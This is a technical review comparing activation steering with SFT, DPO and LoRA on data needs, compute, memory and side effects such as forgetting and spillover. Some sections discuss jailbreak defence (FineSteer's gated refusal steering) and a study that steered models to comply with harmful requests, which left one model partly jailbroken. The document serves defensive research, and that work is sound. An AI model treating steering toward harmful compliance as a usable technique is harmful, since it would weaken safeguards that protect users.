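| Mistral-7B, six high-resource languages | 30.0 | 77.71 | 78.17 | 34.20 |
| Mistral-7B, three low-resource languages | 47.6 | 56.49 | 53.68 | 49.97 |

(The high-resource languages include French and Chinese, and the low-resource ones are Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The scores for the unchanged models are averages over three splits of the data, and the others come from one split.)

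SFT scored higher in six of the nine comparisons, including English on Qwen and Gemma. Steering's largest lead was 6.7 points, in English on Mistral. The study used one split of the data and no repeated runs, so the ranking could easily reverse in the closest comparisons. Both methods did far better than chain-of-thought prompting, but Maraia and colleagues did not test prompts with solved examples.

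The SFT baseline used PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. That is low for ordinary LoRA, and Mistral's weaker SFT results might improve with more tuning. The steering method uses trained networks rather than a fixed vector. For Qwen-2.5-7B, these networks have about 43 million trained parameters, roughly four times as many as the SFT adapters.

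## How many examples each method needs, and what it costs to run

Steering is reputed to need only a few dozen examples and a few kilobytes of storage, and not to slow the model down. This is mostly true of a mean-difference vector, for reasons that elementary statistics explains, but not of the large steering networks that Maraia and colleagues trained.

### Why an average needs few examples

If single measurements vary with a standard deviation of s, the average of N independent measurements has a standard error of s/√N. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the error. Each added example therefore reduces the error less than the one before, and going from 100 to 200 cuts it by only 29%.

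Contrast pairs help by making s smaller. Suppose a true answer raises one coordinate of an activation by 1 on average compared with a false answer. The topic of the question also shifts this coordinate, with a standard deviation of 4.9, and the wording of each answer shifts it with a standard deviation of 1. The variance for a single answer is then 4.9² + 1², or about 25.

With 50 true and 50 false answers to different questions, the standard error of the difference is √((25 + 25)/50) = 1, as large as the effect. If both sets answer the same 50 questions, the variation due to topic cancels and the standard error falls to √((1 + 1)/50) = 0.2. Reaching 0.2 with different questions would take 1,250 answers of each kind. AxBench's 144 examples per concept were unmatched, so the variation due to topic did not cancel in this way.

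A steering vector has thousands of coordinates, but that doesn't by itself raise the number of examples, because each coordinate's average uses all of them. What matters is r, the total spread of the pair differences divided by the length of the true mean difference. When the noise is spread over many dimensions, nearly all of it is perpendicular to the true vector, so the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true vector is about:

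1/√(1 + r²/N)

The table works this out for r = 5, with the true vector's length set to 1.

| Pairs | Length of the noise | Length of the estimated vector | Cosine with the true vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 1.87 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.97 |

A ratio of r = 5 seems realistic. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed mean-difference vectors from random subsets of 500 pairs and compared them with the vector from all 500. On most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. A ratio of 5 would give 0.92 and 0.95. These figures are slightly inflated because each subset is part of the 500 pairs it is compared with.

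The noise also limits how strongly a vector can steer, since increasing the steering strength amplifies the noise too. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an experiment on a "vegan" persona in which vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths. With more pairs, the useful range extended to higher strengths and the persona came through better. At r = 5, going from 25 pairs to 400 would allow four times the strength for the same noise.

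In the same experiments, the raw difference between the two sets of activations shrank as the dataset grew, even though steering improved. The likely reason is that averages of fewer pairs contain more noise, which makes them longer. An average of ten pairs is nearly twice as long as the true vector (third column of the table), and most of the extra length is noise.

Adding more pairs only improves the estimate of the mean difference, so it can't help if the mean difference is a poor direction to steer in.

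### Few parameters don't guarantee few examples

Turner's team at Google DeepMind began with the hypothesis that steering vectors are "more parameter- and sample-efficient" than other methods. A method can have few parameters and still need many examples, or the reverse. Estimating a coin's bias, a single parameter, with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 tosses. MAT-Steer fits 24,579 parameters, and with about 33 TruthfulQA questions it came close to its best score on that benchmark.

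The number of examples a method needs depends on how noisy they are and how much of the behaviour the model already has. Fine-tuning starts from a working model, so if that model is already close to producing the right behaviour, a few examples may be enough, regardless of how many weights fine-tuning changes.

Having few parameters limits how much a method can gain from extra data. Once the estimate of a fixed vector is close to its best value, more examples barely improve it, whereas LoRA can keep learning when to make a change and when not to. We should therefore expect steering's learning curve to flatten early, which may reflect the method's limited capacity as well as efficient use of data.

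### The examples used to choose settings

Papers usually count only the examples used to compute the vector. Li and colleagues write that ITI needs as few as 40 samples, but each sample is a TruthfulQA question with about seven labelled answers, so 40 samples supply nearly 300 labelled answers. They also used another 5% of the benchmark as validation data to choose the number of attention heads and the steering strength, which brings the total to 81 questions.

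MAT-Steer's smallest reported training set had 33 questions, but Nguyen and colleagues also used a development set of about 82 questions to choose the layer, the penalty weights and the width of the similarity function. If the development set stayed the same size throughout, MAT-Steer used about 115 questions in total and DPO used about 409, which is 3.6 times as many rather than 10.

Cui and Chen's smallest experiment used 12 training questions and 4 validation questions. They searched 18 layers and strengths from 0.25 to 32, which gave at least 144 combinations. Accuracy on four questions can take only five values, so many of these combinations must have tied. The search can't have contributed much at that size, and any gain must have come from settings that work reasonably well on most tasks.

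Based on their larger experiments, Cui and Chen recommend a layer in the middle third of the model and a strength of about 1. A developer who adopts these defaults does not have to search for settings for every new behaviour.

SFT and DPO also need examples beyond the training set, to choose a learning rate and decide when to stop. Google DeepMind used 256 validation questions to pick the best checkpoint in its LoRA runs, however few examples it trained on.

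### Learning curves

MAT-Steer scored 60.05 on TruthfulQA with 10% of the training data, while DPO scored 55.98 and SFT 54.12 with all of it. The full training set had about 327 TruthfulQA questions, so MAT-Steer used about 33. Nguyen and colleagues don't give the sizes of their ToxiGen and BBQ training sets, so we can't calculate how many examples it used from those. They report that MAT-Steer matched or beat fully trained SFT and DPO with less than 20% of the data.

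MAT-Steer's score fell by only 1.9 points when the data was cut by 90%, and it kept 84% of its gain over the unchanged model. This is good evidence that it needs little data. The evidence that it beats DPO is weaker, because its 4.1-point lead is about 1.2 standard errors on the cautious calculation used earlier for the full-data results, and because the low LoRA learning rate probably lowered the trained baselines' scores at every data size.

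The limit of "10 iterations" may have held SFT and DPO back most at the small dataset sizes. If it means ten passes through the data, cutting the data by 90% also cuts the number of weight updates by 90%. The SFT and DPO curves would then reflect both fewer examples and less training. Anyone fine-tuning on 33 questions could make more passes.

With ITI, too, truthfulness soon stopped rising as Li and colleagues used a larger share of the TruthfulQA questions to find the heads and directions. They concluded that the truthful direction is easy to find. Their main results are consistent with this. ITI's combined score for truth and informativeness was 43.5% with about 41 training questions, and 42.3% in a different experiment with about half the benchmark, roughly ten times as many questions. The two experiments used different intervention strengths and test procedures, so the small drop means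 little, but there is no sign that the extra data helped.

That plateau can also be read less favourably, because few-shot prompting did better than ITI with the same 41 questions, and giving ITI more data didn't close the gap.

Cui and Chen ran their method with between 12 and 2,400 training questions. As the number of questions grew, accuracy rose gradually on most of the 15 behaviour tasks, and only moderately overall. It reached 100% almost at once on the sycophancy test, probably mainly because that test is easy to game. Their best variant for social bias builds contrast pairs only from the model's mistakes, so a model that is right 72% of the time would supply only three or four pairs from 12 questions. These results are still evidence that very small training sets can work.

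However, the TruthfulQA curve in that study is hard to reconcile with its plan to test every run on 800 questions. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so only the smallest training set (12 questions for training and 4 for validation) would leave enough for the test.

### One example for a vector, sixteen for LoRA

In Google DeepMind's work on the first version of Gemini 1.5, one BiPO update on one TruthfulQA question produced a vector that raised validation accuracy by 10.5 percentage points, or about 27 of the 256 questions. Several other random seeds gave gains of 7 points.

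One update can have such a large effect because the team rescaled each vector to about 5% of the average length of the activations before testing it, so the example only had to determine the vector's direction.

That direction probably carries little information about truth, since a question about broken mirrors has nothing to do with how to get a perfect SAT score. The vector more likely brought out something the model could already do, such as reading the options more carefully or using the odd-one-out trick. The team had also tuned the settings thoroughly beforehand, so the experiment used far more than one question.

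With the second version of Gemini 1.5, one example no longer gave a statistically significant gain. The validation set was so small that the team needed a gain of about 10 points to be confident of an effect, so they could have missed a modest benefit. But LoRA gained 13 points from 16 examples on that version, even though a rank-one LoRA in every layer has far more parameters than a single vector. With prompting, accuracy on the second version of Gemini 1.5 Pro also rose, from about 83% with no examples to over 95% with 256.

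One contrast pair also worked about as well as 306 in the honesty experiments on censored Qwen3 models. This is consistent with the cosine of 0.20 in the table above, because a carefully written pair that differs in only one respect can have a much lower r than pairs from an ordinary dataset.

### LinEAS with 32 and 1,024 examples

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, designed a steering method for very small datasets. LinEAS edits the activation z at each of many layers:

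ω ⊙ z + b

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, so each coordinate has its own scale and shift. If every scale is 1, this just adds an ordinary steering vector at each layer.

To train the scales and shifts, LinEAS sorts the edited values of one coordinate on toxic sentences and the unedited values on harmless sentences, then compares the two lists rank by rank. If the edited values are 1, 2 and 3 and the harmless ones are 4, 5 and 6, every gap is 3 and the mean squared gap is 9. The loss is the sum of these mean squared gaps over all coordinates and layers. Lin-AcT, an earlier method from the same group, fits each layer separately with a formula, whereas LinEAS trains all the layers together, so the edit at one layer is adjusted for the edits before it.

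Rodríguez and colleagues trained on 32 toxic and 32 harmless online comments, then repeated the experiment with 1,024 of each. They tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on RealToxicityPrompts and on TET, a set of 2,546 prompts written to draw out toxic replies. The table gives the percentage of toxic outputs, averaged over the four models.

| Method | RealToxicityPrompts, 32 examples | 1,024 examples | TET, 32 examples | 1,024 examples |
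|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.8 | 3.8 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| ITI with the classifier direction | 2.2 | 1.5 | 15.3 | 11.8 |
| Lin-AcT | 1.9 | 1.3 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| LinEAS | 1.5 | 1.3 | 11.1 | 9.9 |
| LoRA trained by reinforcement learning | 1.3 | 0.9 | 5.8 | 3.2 |

LinEAS was the best of these steering methods with 32 examples, but its average lead over Lin-AcT almost disappeared with 1,024. In the paper's table for 1,024 examples, ITI did better than LinEAS on TET with Gemma-2-2B, and Lin-AcT did slightly better than LinEAS with the other three models. These results contradict the paper's text, which describes LinEAS as beating all other methods by a large margin here.

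Rodríguez and colleagues also describe LinEAS as often on a par with LoRA. That holds for RealToxicityPrompts on the two smallest models. On TET with 32 examples, LoRA did better on all four models, and on three of them LinEAS left between 1.6 and 2.4 times as much toxicity as LoRA. LoRA also gained most from extra data, which cut its remaining TET toxicity by 44%, compared with 11% for LinEAS. We would expect this if steering reaches its limit with less data than LoRA.

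Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that LoRA had a large advantage here. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model's continuations using scores from the same classifier that scored the final test. The model could also write new continuations for each prompt, so 32 prompts supplied more than 32 labels. The experiment is good evidence that training about a million parameters on 32 prompts can work, but it doesn't show how SFT or DPO would perform with 32 examples.

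ReFT, which has fewer parameters than LoRA, did much worse. On RealToxicityPrompts, its outputs were more toxic with 1,024 training examples than with 32 on every model. More data shouldn't increase toxicity, so the training settings are probably the cause.

The 32 examples also don't include the evaluation needed to choose where to steer. Rodríguez and colleagues tried two types of layer for each method and reported the one that gave lower toxicity in the evaluation. At the worse layer type, the ITI variant raised DeepSeek-7B's toxicity from 4.3% to 7.2%. LinEAS reduced toxicity at both layer types on every model, which is an advantage when there is little data for choosing between them.

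### The small-data results together

The table lists the small-data results that have a baseline. Gains are in percentage points and are comparable only within a row, because the rows use different scores. The example counts exclude validation questions.

| Method | Training examples | Model | Gain | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAT-Steer | About 33 questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1 on TruthfulQA (MC2) | With about 327 questions: DPO 6.1, SFT 4.2 |
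| ITI | About 41 questions | LLaMA-7B | 13.0 on TruthfulQA (truthful and informative) | With the same number: few-shot prompting 19.0, SFT 5.6 |
| BiPO vector | 1 question | Gemini 1.5, first version | 10.5 on TruthfulQA (MC1) | 256 examples in the prompt: about 4 |
| BiPO vector | 1 question | Gemini 1.5, second version | Not significant | LoRA with 16 questions: 13 |
| LinEAS | 32 toxic and 32 harmless comments | Average of four models | 9.0 less toxicity on TET | LoRA with PPO: 14.3 less |
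| LinEAS | 1,024 of each | Average of four models | 10.2 less toxicity on TET | LoRA with PPO: 16.9 less |

Steering can clearly work with a few dozen examples, but the evidence that it needs fewer than fine-tuning is weaker. That evidence comes mostly from MAT-Steer and ITI, whose SFT baselines were probably undertrained. LoRA did well on small training sets when researchers made a serious attempt to use it, on the second version of Gemini 1.5 and in the LinEAS study.

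### The cost of training

Computing a mean-difference vector from 100 contrast pairs takes 200 forward runs of the model, one for each answer. LoRA training also needs a backward pass, which takes roughly as much compute as a forward run when most weights are frozen. Ten passes of SFT over the 100 desired answers therefore take about as much compute as 2,000 forward runs. Ten passes of DPO take about as much as 4,200, because DPO processes both answers in each pair and also needs the reference model's probabilities.

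A vector trained by gradient descent loses most of this advantage, because each step needs a backward pass as well.

Searching for settings can take more compute than any of this. Testing 144 combinations of layer and strength on 82 validation questions takes about 11,800 model runs. Trying six learning rates for SFT would take about as much compute, since each one needs a new training run.

With 32 examples, Rodríguez and colleagues measured training times of 4 seconds for the ITI variant, 16 seconds for Lin-AcT, 564 seconds for LinEAS and 5,940 seconds for LoRA with PPO. PPO is a slow way to train LoRA because the model has to generate text during training, so the gap between steering and SFT is smaller than the gap measured here.

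Cui and Chen report that a full run of their method on a benchmark of 4,000 questions takes about 103 seconds, compared with hours or days for reinforcement learning. That figure probably doesn't cover their widest search, because testing 144 settings on 800 validation questions in that time would require more than 1,100 runs a second.

Fast training is useful when a model needs to be changed quickly. One of the original hopes at Google DeepMind was to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safety training. The difference between two minutes and an hour matters much less to a developer who needs one lasting change.

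### Memory and compute when the model runs

In *On representation steering* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, who also led the work on ReFT, objected that papers call steering "very cheap" without checking how much compute the alternatives use. Wu's estimates suggest that a prompt also takes almost no compute. That conclusion is mostly right, although several of the figures are wrong.

A prompt takes up memory because the model keeps two vectors, a key and a value, for every token at every layer, so that later tokens can refer back to them. Wu's formula for a prompt of x tokens in a model with L layers is:

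x · (dₖ + dᵥ) · L

Here dₖ and dᵥ are the sizes of the key and the value. Wu sets both to 64, which covers only one small attention head. In each of its 32 layers, Llama-3.1-8B stores 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value, or 65,536 numbers per token in total. At two bytes a number, a 100-token prompt takes 13 MB, about 1,600 times the 8 kB of a steering vector.

The prompt's share of this memory equals its share of the tokens, whatever the sizes of the keys and values. A 100-token prompt takes up 2.4% of the memory in a context of 4,096 tokens and 0.6% in a context of 16,384. A 400-token prompt takes up 2.4% in the longer context and falls below 1% only past 40,000 tokens. Wu puts the share below 1% beyond 16,000 tokens for prompts of up to 400 tokens, which is too low for the longest of these prompts.

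Wu's compute formula omits the multilayer perceptrons, which hold about 80% of the weights in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The published numbers also don't follow from the formula. For a 400-token prompt in a 16,384-token context, the formula gives 0.11%, Wu's table gives 0.06% and the text gives 0.001%.

A corrected estimate is easy to make. For each new token, a layer of Llama-3.1-8B does about 218 million multiplications with its weights, plus 8,192 for every token it refers back to. Since 218 million divided by 8,192 is about 26,600, a steering prompt of x tokens raises the compute for each generated token by:

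x/(26,600 + C)

For a 100-token prompt, the increase is 0.37% when the context contains 512 other tokens, 0.33% when it contains 4,096 and 0.23% when it contains 16,384. These increases are tiny, though larger than Wu's figures for long contexts.

The next table compares the methods on Llama-3.1-8B with a 4,096-token context. The memory column shows each method's extra memory as a percentage of the memory used by the keys and values.

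| Method | Storage | Extra memory | Extra compute per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One steering vector | 8 kB | 0.0015% | 0.00005% |
| LoRA, rank 8, one square matrix | 131 kB | 0.02% | 0.0008% |
| LoRA, rank 8, every layer matrix, kept separate | 42 MB | 7.8% | 0.26% |
| The same LoRA, merged into the weights | 42 MB | None | None |
| 100-token prompt | Text only | 2.4% | 0.33% |
| 400-token prompt | Text only | 9.8% | 1.3% |

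Wu's comparison uses LoRA at a single layer and keeps it separate from the model's weights. In practice, developers often train LoRA in every layer, which takes much more compute, and then merge it into the weights, which removes the extra compute at inference. ITI's vectors can also be merged, into the model's bias terms. Gated steering can't be merged this way because its strength depends on the input.

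These estimates leave out the computation needed to process the steering prompt. If a user asks a 50-token question and gets a 200-token answer, a 100-token prompt adds 40% to the number of tokens the model processes. The model processes the prompt tokens in parallel, so the delay is short, and a server that reuses the stored keys and values does this work only once. Without that reuse, prompting takes substantially more computation for short exchanges than the table shows.

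Long few-shot prompts use a lot of memory and compute. If each of the 256 examples in the Gemini study's prompt took 80 tokens, the prompt would occupy 2.7 GB of memory on Llama-3.1-8B and raise the compute for each generated token by about 75% in an otherwise short conversation. A steering vector or a LoRA that gives the same accuracy would need far less of both.

Papers often mention that steering vectors also take less storage than adapters. Cui and Chen compare a vector of less than 10 kB with a LoRA adapter of about 50 MB and report a 5,000-fold saving. The ratio is right for an adapter of that size, but both files are small next to Llama-3.1-8B, which takes up about 16 GB. Ten switchable behaviours would need 80 kB for vectors or 420 MB for separate rank-8 adapters, and either would fit easily beside the model. Merging each adapter into its own copy of the model would take 160 GB, so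 merging makes sense mainly for a change that every user should get.

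## Effects on general capabilities and other behaviours

The extra memory and compute that most of these methods need is a minor drawback. Damage to the model's other abilities can be a much larger one, and steering and fine-tuning cause it in different ways.

### Two routes to damage

A fixed steering vector acts on every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the target behaviour. Xu and colleagues argue that stronger steering does more damage because it pushes activations out of the region that later layers handle well.

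Fine-tuning changes weights that other tasks also use. A weight change ΔW alters the layer's output for another task's input x unless ΔWx is zero. The rank-one LoRA addition in the earlier worked example had A = (1, −0.25). For an unrelated task, it would not change the output for an activation of (1, 4), but it would add 1.75 times the vector v for an activation of (2, 1). The basic SFT loss covers only the training examples, so it does not penalise such changes on other tasks.

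Researchers call the loss of older abilities forgetting, though the word may overstate how much is usually destroyed. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning often modifies a model's existing mechanisms rather than entirely replacing them.

### Capability as steering strength rises

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that MMLU accuracy falls as the strength of a steering vector for the concept "evil" rises. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that stronger steering usually makes the target concept more present in a reply, but past a certain point the model follows instructions less well and writes less fluently. The score combining these measures peaks at moderate strengths. This pattern is clearest for broad targets. For narrowly specified ones, extra strength brings smaller and less consistent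 gains.

How much capability a model loses also depends on the steering rule. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests three rules (SwFC, StTP and StMP) on Llama-3.3-70B, which scores about 82% on MMLU without steering. The table gives the approximate change in percentage points.

| Steering rule | Honesty | Compassion |
|---|---|---|
| SwFC | −13 | −7 |
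| StTP | −16 | −4 |
| StMP | Within 3 | Within 3 |

At higher strengths, SwFC fell below 25% on one test, which is worse than guessing. StTP did badly on honesty because neutral text lies on the wrong side of the boundary it uses to separate honest from dishonest activations. It therefore steered ordinary questions strongly, even though they needed no correction.

Cui and Chen found negligible changes on MMLU for most of their tasks, but large drops for sycophancy and TruthfulQA, the two tasks closest to truthfulness. Their search had picked steering strengths of up to 32 for sycophancy and 8 for TruthfulQA. When they limited the strength to 5, the average loss on these two tasks fell to 9%, which is still substantial.

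In Maraia and colleagues' experiments on believable but invalid arguments, perplexity barely changed at the best steering strengths, about 0.4 to 0.6, but rose markedly at 0.8 and above. Factual knowledge was less robust, because their method pushes activations towards abstract versions of arguments and so suppresses the content that factual questions depend on. Performance on formal logic often declined less.

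The loss can be much larger in free text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* reports an average coherence score of 49.3 for steered replies and about 88 for prompted ones. The average relevance score was 44.0 with steering, and 78.6 and 82.4 with two kinds of prompt. These averages cover all the trials, so they may include settings that a developer would reject.

There is little evidence comparing how steering and training trade off the intended change in behaviour against side effects. The closest is Yang and colleagues' toxicity experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, where DPO gave lower toxicity and lower perplexity than a weak form of steering at either of two strengths.

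### Forgetting after SFT and DPO

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 80 billion parameters after they were trained on legal or medical material mixed with general data. SFT used 60,000 examples and DPO used 126,000 preference pairs. The tests covered knowledge and reasoning, default habits such as reply length, and skills such as following instructions and using tools. Every result is a percentage change from the original model.

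SFT reduced general capabilities far more than DPO did. When Thede and colleagues matched the training conditions, the average change was −12.66% for SFT and −2.71% for DPO. For the Llama models trained on legal data, SFT lowered the reasoning score by 8.2% and DPO by 1.2%. SFT also lowered Llama's multilingual performance by as much as 29.4% and its instruction-following by 13.5%. Running DPO after SFT reduced the instruction-following loss to 1.7%, so SFT had not permanently removed the ability.

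The comparison may make SFT look worse than it is, for two reasons. First, some of the drift is not obviously harmful. Llama's replies became 35.8% less verbose, which CapTrack counts as forgetting but some users would welcome. Second, matching the training conditions doesn't ensure that the models learn the same amount. DPO's reference model keeps the trained model near its starting point, so DPO may cause less forgetting partly because it changes the model less.

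SFT with LoRA also caused forgetting, and higher ranks increased both legal performance and forgetting. Thede and colleagues found the same trade-off when they merged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Lowering the rank and merging the weights both reduce forgetting by giving up some of the gain, so these results don't show that either method causes less forgetting for the same gain.

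Choosing training settings carefully may give a better trade-off between learning a new task and keeping existing capabilities. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds that SFT runs with similar gains on a new task can differ greatly in how much existing capability they preserve. Low learning rates and small batches caused little forgetting, while aggressive settings could cause catastrophic forgetting. When tuned for both gain and retention, SFT was highly competitive with SDFT, a method meant to avoid forgetting. CapTrack used one fixed training configuration for all its models, so its SFT figures don't show the least damage SFT can do.

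As noted earlier, MAT-Steer's SFT baseline probably scored lower because of its low learning rate. That low rate may also have preserved the model's other abilities, so a stronger SFT baseline would need its own check for forgetting.

DPO again did little damage in *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which teaches models new facts in two stages. The first stage, continued pretraining on new text, caused about 89% of the total drop in performance across six general benchmarks, and the DPO stage caused the rest. Half of the DPO training data was general preference data, included to preserve older abilities, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this data from that of DPO itself.

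A small fine-tune on TruthfulQA would not necessarily reduce a model's abilities by 12%. CapTrack fine-tuned its models on tens of thousands of examples, while most of the training sets in the steering comparisons are far smaller. Li and colleagues' SFT baseline also hardly changed the model's predictions on web text.

### Preserved on which test?

In the Gemini 1.5 study, the vector trained on a single TruthfulQA question lowered MMLU by only 1.0 point and raised HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, by 0.6. By choosing vectors that also preserved multiple-choice scores, the researchers could keep about 11 of the 16 points that the best vector gained on TruthfulQA. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, however, the vectors improved TruthfulQA only slightly and lowered MMLU. The researchers concluded that a production system would need gated steering.

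Both tests used MMLU questions, so the contrast supports the suspicion that one-letter answers miss damage that builds up over longer ones.

MAT-Steer's main check was weaker than either of these. Nguyen and colleagues used BLEU accuracy to score the wording of free-form answers to TruthfulQA itself. A model could do well on this and still have lost its ability to do arithmetic, so MAT-Steer's effect on general ability remains mostly unknown.

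A narrow set of tests can also miss damage from fine-tuning. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% on an instruction-following test, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%.

### Gating and FineSteer

A fair test of a remedy for side effects holds the target effect constant, since any method can reduce side effects by intervening less. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test. It steers models to refuse jailbreaks and determines for each prompt whether to intervene.

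FineSteer first collects the activations of prompts that need steering and finds the few directions along which they vary most. These directions form a subspace, V. For a new prompt with activation h, it calculates:

s = ‖Vᵀ(h − μ)‖² / ‖h − μ‖²

Here μ is the average activation of the prompts that need steering. The ratio s is the share of the new activation's squared distance from μ that lies within the subspace. If the squared distance is 25 and 20 of it lies in the subspace, s is 0.8. The gate opens when s is high. Its threshold can be learned from only the prompts that need steering, or from ordinary prompts as well.

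FineSteer then builds a vector for the prompt. It groups the differences between desired and undesired activations into clusters, mixes the cluster averages in proportions that depend on the prompt, and adds a small learned correction.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. XSTest consists of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and its column gives the share the model answered. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. TruthFlow and AlphaSteer are earlier steering methods, and AlphaSteer is the only baseline that learns when to steer.

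| Method | Jailbreaks blocked (%) | XSTest answered (%) | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20.6 | 96.4 | 76 | 97 |
| BiPO vector | 99.7 | 7.2 | 36 | 41 |
| TruthFlow | 97.9 | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaSteer | 97.4 | 95.7 | 74 | 95 |
| FineSteer | 99.3 | 96.0 | 75 | 95 |

All four methods blocked nearly all the jailbreaks, but only the two with a gate left the model usable. In an ablation, FineSteer blocked 97% of one difficult attack with or without its gate, but its GSM8K score fell from 95% to 34% when the gate was removed. This is the strongest evidence available that gating reduces damage to the model without reducing the target effect.

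The tailored vectors instead helped the model block more attempts at the attack. With the gate and one fixed vector, the model scored 94% on GSM8K but blocked only 88% of attempts at the same attack.

BiPO and TruthFlow might have done less harm at a lower strength, but they would then have let some attacks through. Jailbreaks also look quite unlike school mathematics, which makes the two easier for a gate to separate, so the XSTest score is more impressive than the mathematics results. FineSteer tests the side effects of its jailbreak vectors but not of its truthfulness vectors, which are harder to gate. It also has no SFT or DPO baseline, so it doesn't show whether gated steering preserves more than training does.

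### Other ways to limit the damage

A developer can also steer only a short stretch of tokens instead of the whole reply. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steers OLMo 3 7B to refuse harmful requests, starting at the last token of the prompt. Steering a short stretch kept most of the effect and preserved more of the model's MMLU-Pro score. In one example, an edit at a single token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it completed the refusal without further steering. This should work best for behaviours that depend on the opening words, and less well for preventing false claims, which can appear anywhere in a long answer.

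Another approach penalises side effects during training. In 2024, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues built a CAA vector, then trained the model so that adding the vector would change its predictions as little as possible on unrelated prompts. Averaging the resulting weights with those of a LoRA-trained model worked even better. The method loses one advantage of steering because it changes the model's weights.

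Xu and colleagues' remedy, SPLIT, leaves the choice of what to train open. Let L⁺ and L⁻ be the SFT losses on the desired and undesired answers. SPLIT minimises:

λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻ + γ · max(0, θ − (L⁻ − L⁺))

The first two terms train the model to keep both answers probable, since both are well written. The last term trains it to prefer the desired answer, but drops to zero once that answer's loss is at least θ lower than the other's, so the loss doesn't reward a stronger preference. For example, if θ is 3 and the losses are 2 for the desired answer and 4 for the other, the difference is 2 and the last term is γ.

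The Gemma-2-9B results include three pairs of runs with equal concept scores on AxBench. Within each pair, a higher overall score means the replies stayed more relevant or fluent for the same target effect.

| Concept score | What they trained | Loss | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.700 | One vector | SFT | 1.449 |
| 1.700 | One vector | RePS | 1.555 |
| 1.775 | Weights in one layer | RePS | 1.636 |
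| 1.775 | LoRA | SPLIT | 1.641 |
| 1.850 | Weights in one layer | SPLIT | 1.623 |
| 1.850 | One vector | SPLIT | 1.648 |

At equal effect, the largest gap in reply quality is between two training losses for the same vector. In the last pair, changing weights instead of activations made almost no difference. The test covers only ten concepts and measures the quality of the steered replies, not knowledge or reasoning. Still, it does not support the idea that steering inherently does less damage than training, or more.

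### Spillover between behaviours

A steering vector can change how a model treats its users without changing its exam scores. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked for such side effects, which they call entanglement, in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered each model to be less biased, to hallucinate less or to comply with harmful requests, then tested it on 17 datasets covering these behaviours and others, such as sycophancy, political views and moral judgement.

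They summarise spillover as the root mean square of the changes on all the tests outside the target area:

√[(1/n) Σ (score after steering − score before)²]

If four scores change by +6, −6, 0 and 0 points, the spillover is √(72/4), or 4.2. Squaring removes the sign, so an accidental improvement counts as much as a decline of the same size.

Steering had little effect on reasoning scores, with spillover below 2% in every case. Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, by more than 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models. Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Llama also became partly jailbroken and more biased, even when the steering was gated.

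Reasoning appeared stable, but the models answered those questions with a single token, and scoring such answers can miss failures that appear in longer ones. On the political test, about two thirds of Llama's written answers named neither of the two options offered. Siu and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities of the options for that test, which recovers a preference but ignores the model's failure to answer.

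The next table gives the gain on the target behaviour divided by the spillover, so higher is better. DIM removes a mean-difference direction from the activations throughout the model. ACE resets the activation's position along such a direction at one layer. The PCA method adds a direction of greatest variation, and LAT applies PCA to differences between randomly paired activations.

| Method | Hallucination: Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Bias: Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
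|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | −0.66 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 5.22 | 5.46 | 6.76 |
| ACE | −0.96 | 0.32 | 1.16 | 2.00 | 4.08 | 2.09 |
| CAA | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.23 | −0.41 | 4.14 | −0.05 |
| PCA | −0.79 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 1.77 | 2.12 | 5.18 |
| LAT | −0.31 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 7.05 | 1.40 | 8.70 |

Ratios of improvement to spillover were much higher for reducing bias than for reducing hallucination, where only two of the 15 ratios exceed 1. However, a high ratio doesn't always mean a large improvement. LAT's ratios of 7.05 and 8.70 come from modest improvements with very little spillover.

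Spillover can't be negative, so a negative ratio must come from a negative gain, which means that steering made the target behaviour worse. Siu and colleagues instead interpret a negative ratio as showing that spillover grew more than the target improved.

For these results, Siu and colleagues discarded any vector that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions (a divergence above 0.1). Without this check, spillover often more than doubled. Gating kept the full effect on harmful requests with much less spillover, but it worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the gate's threshold.

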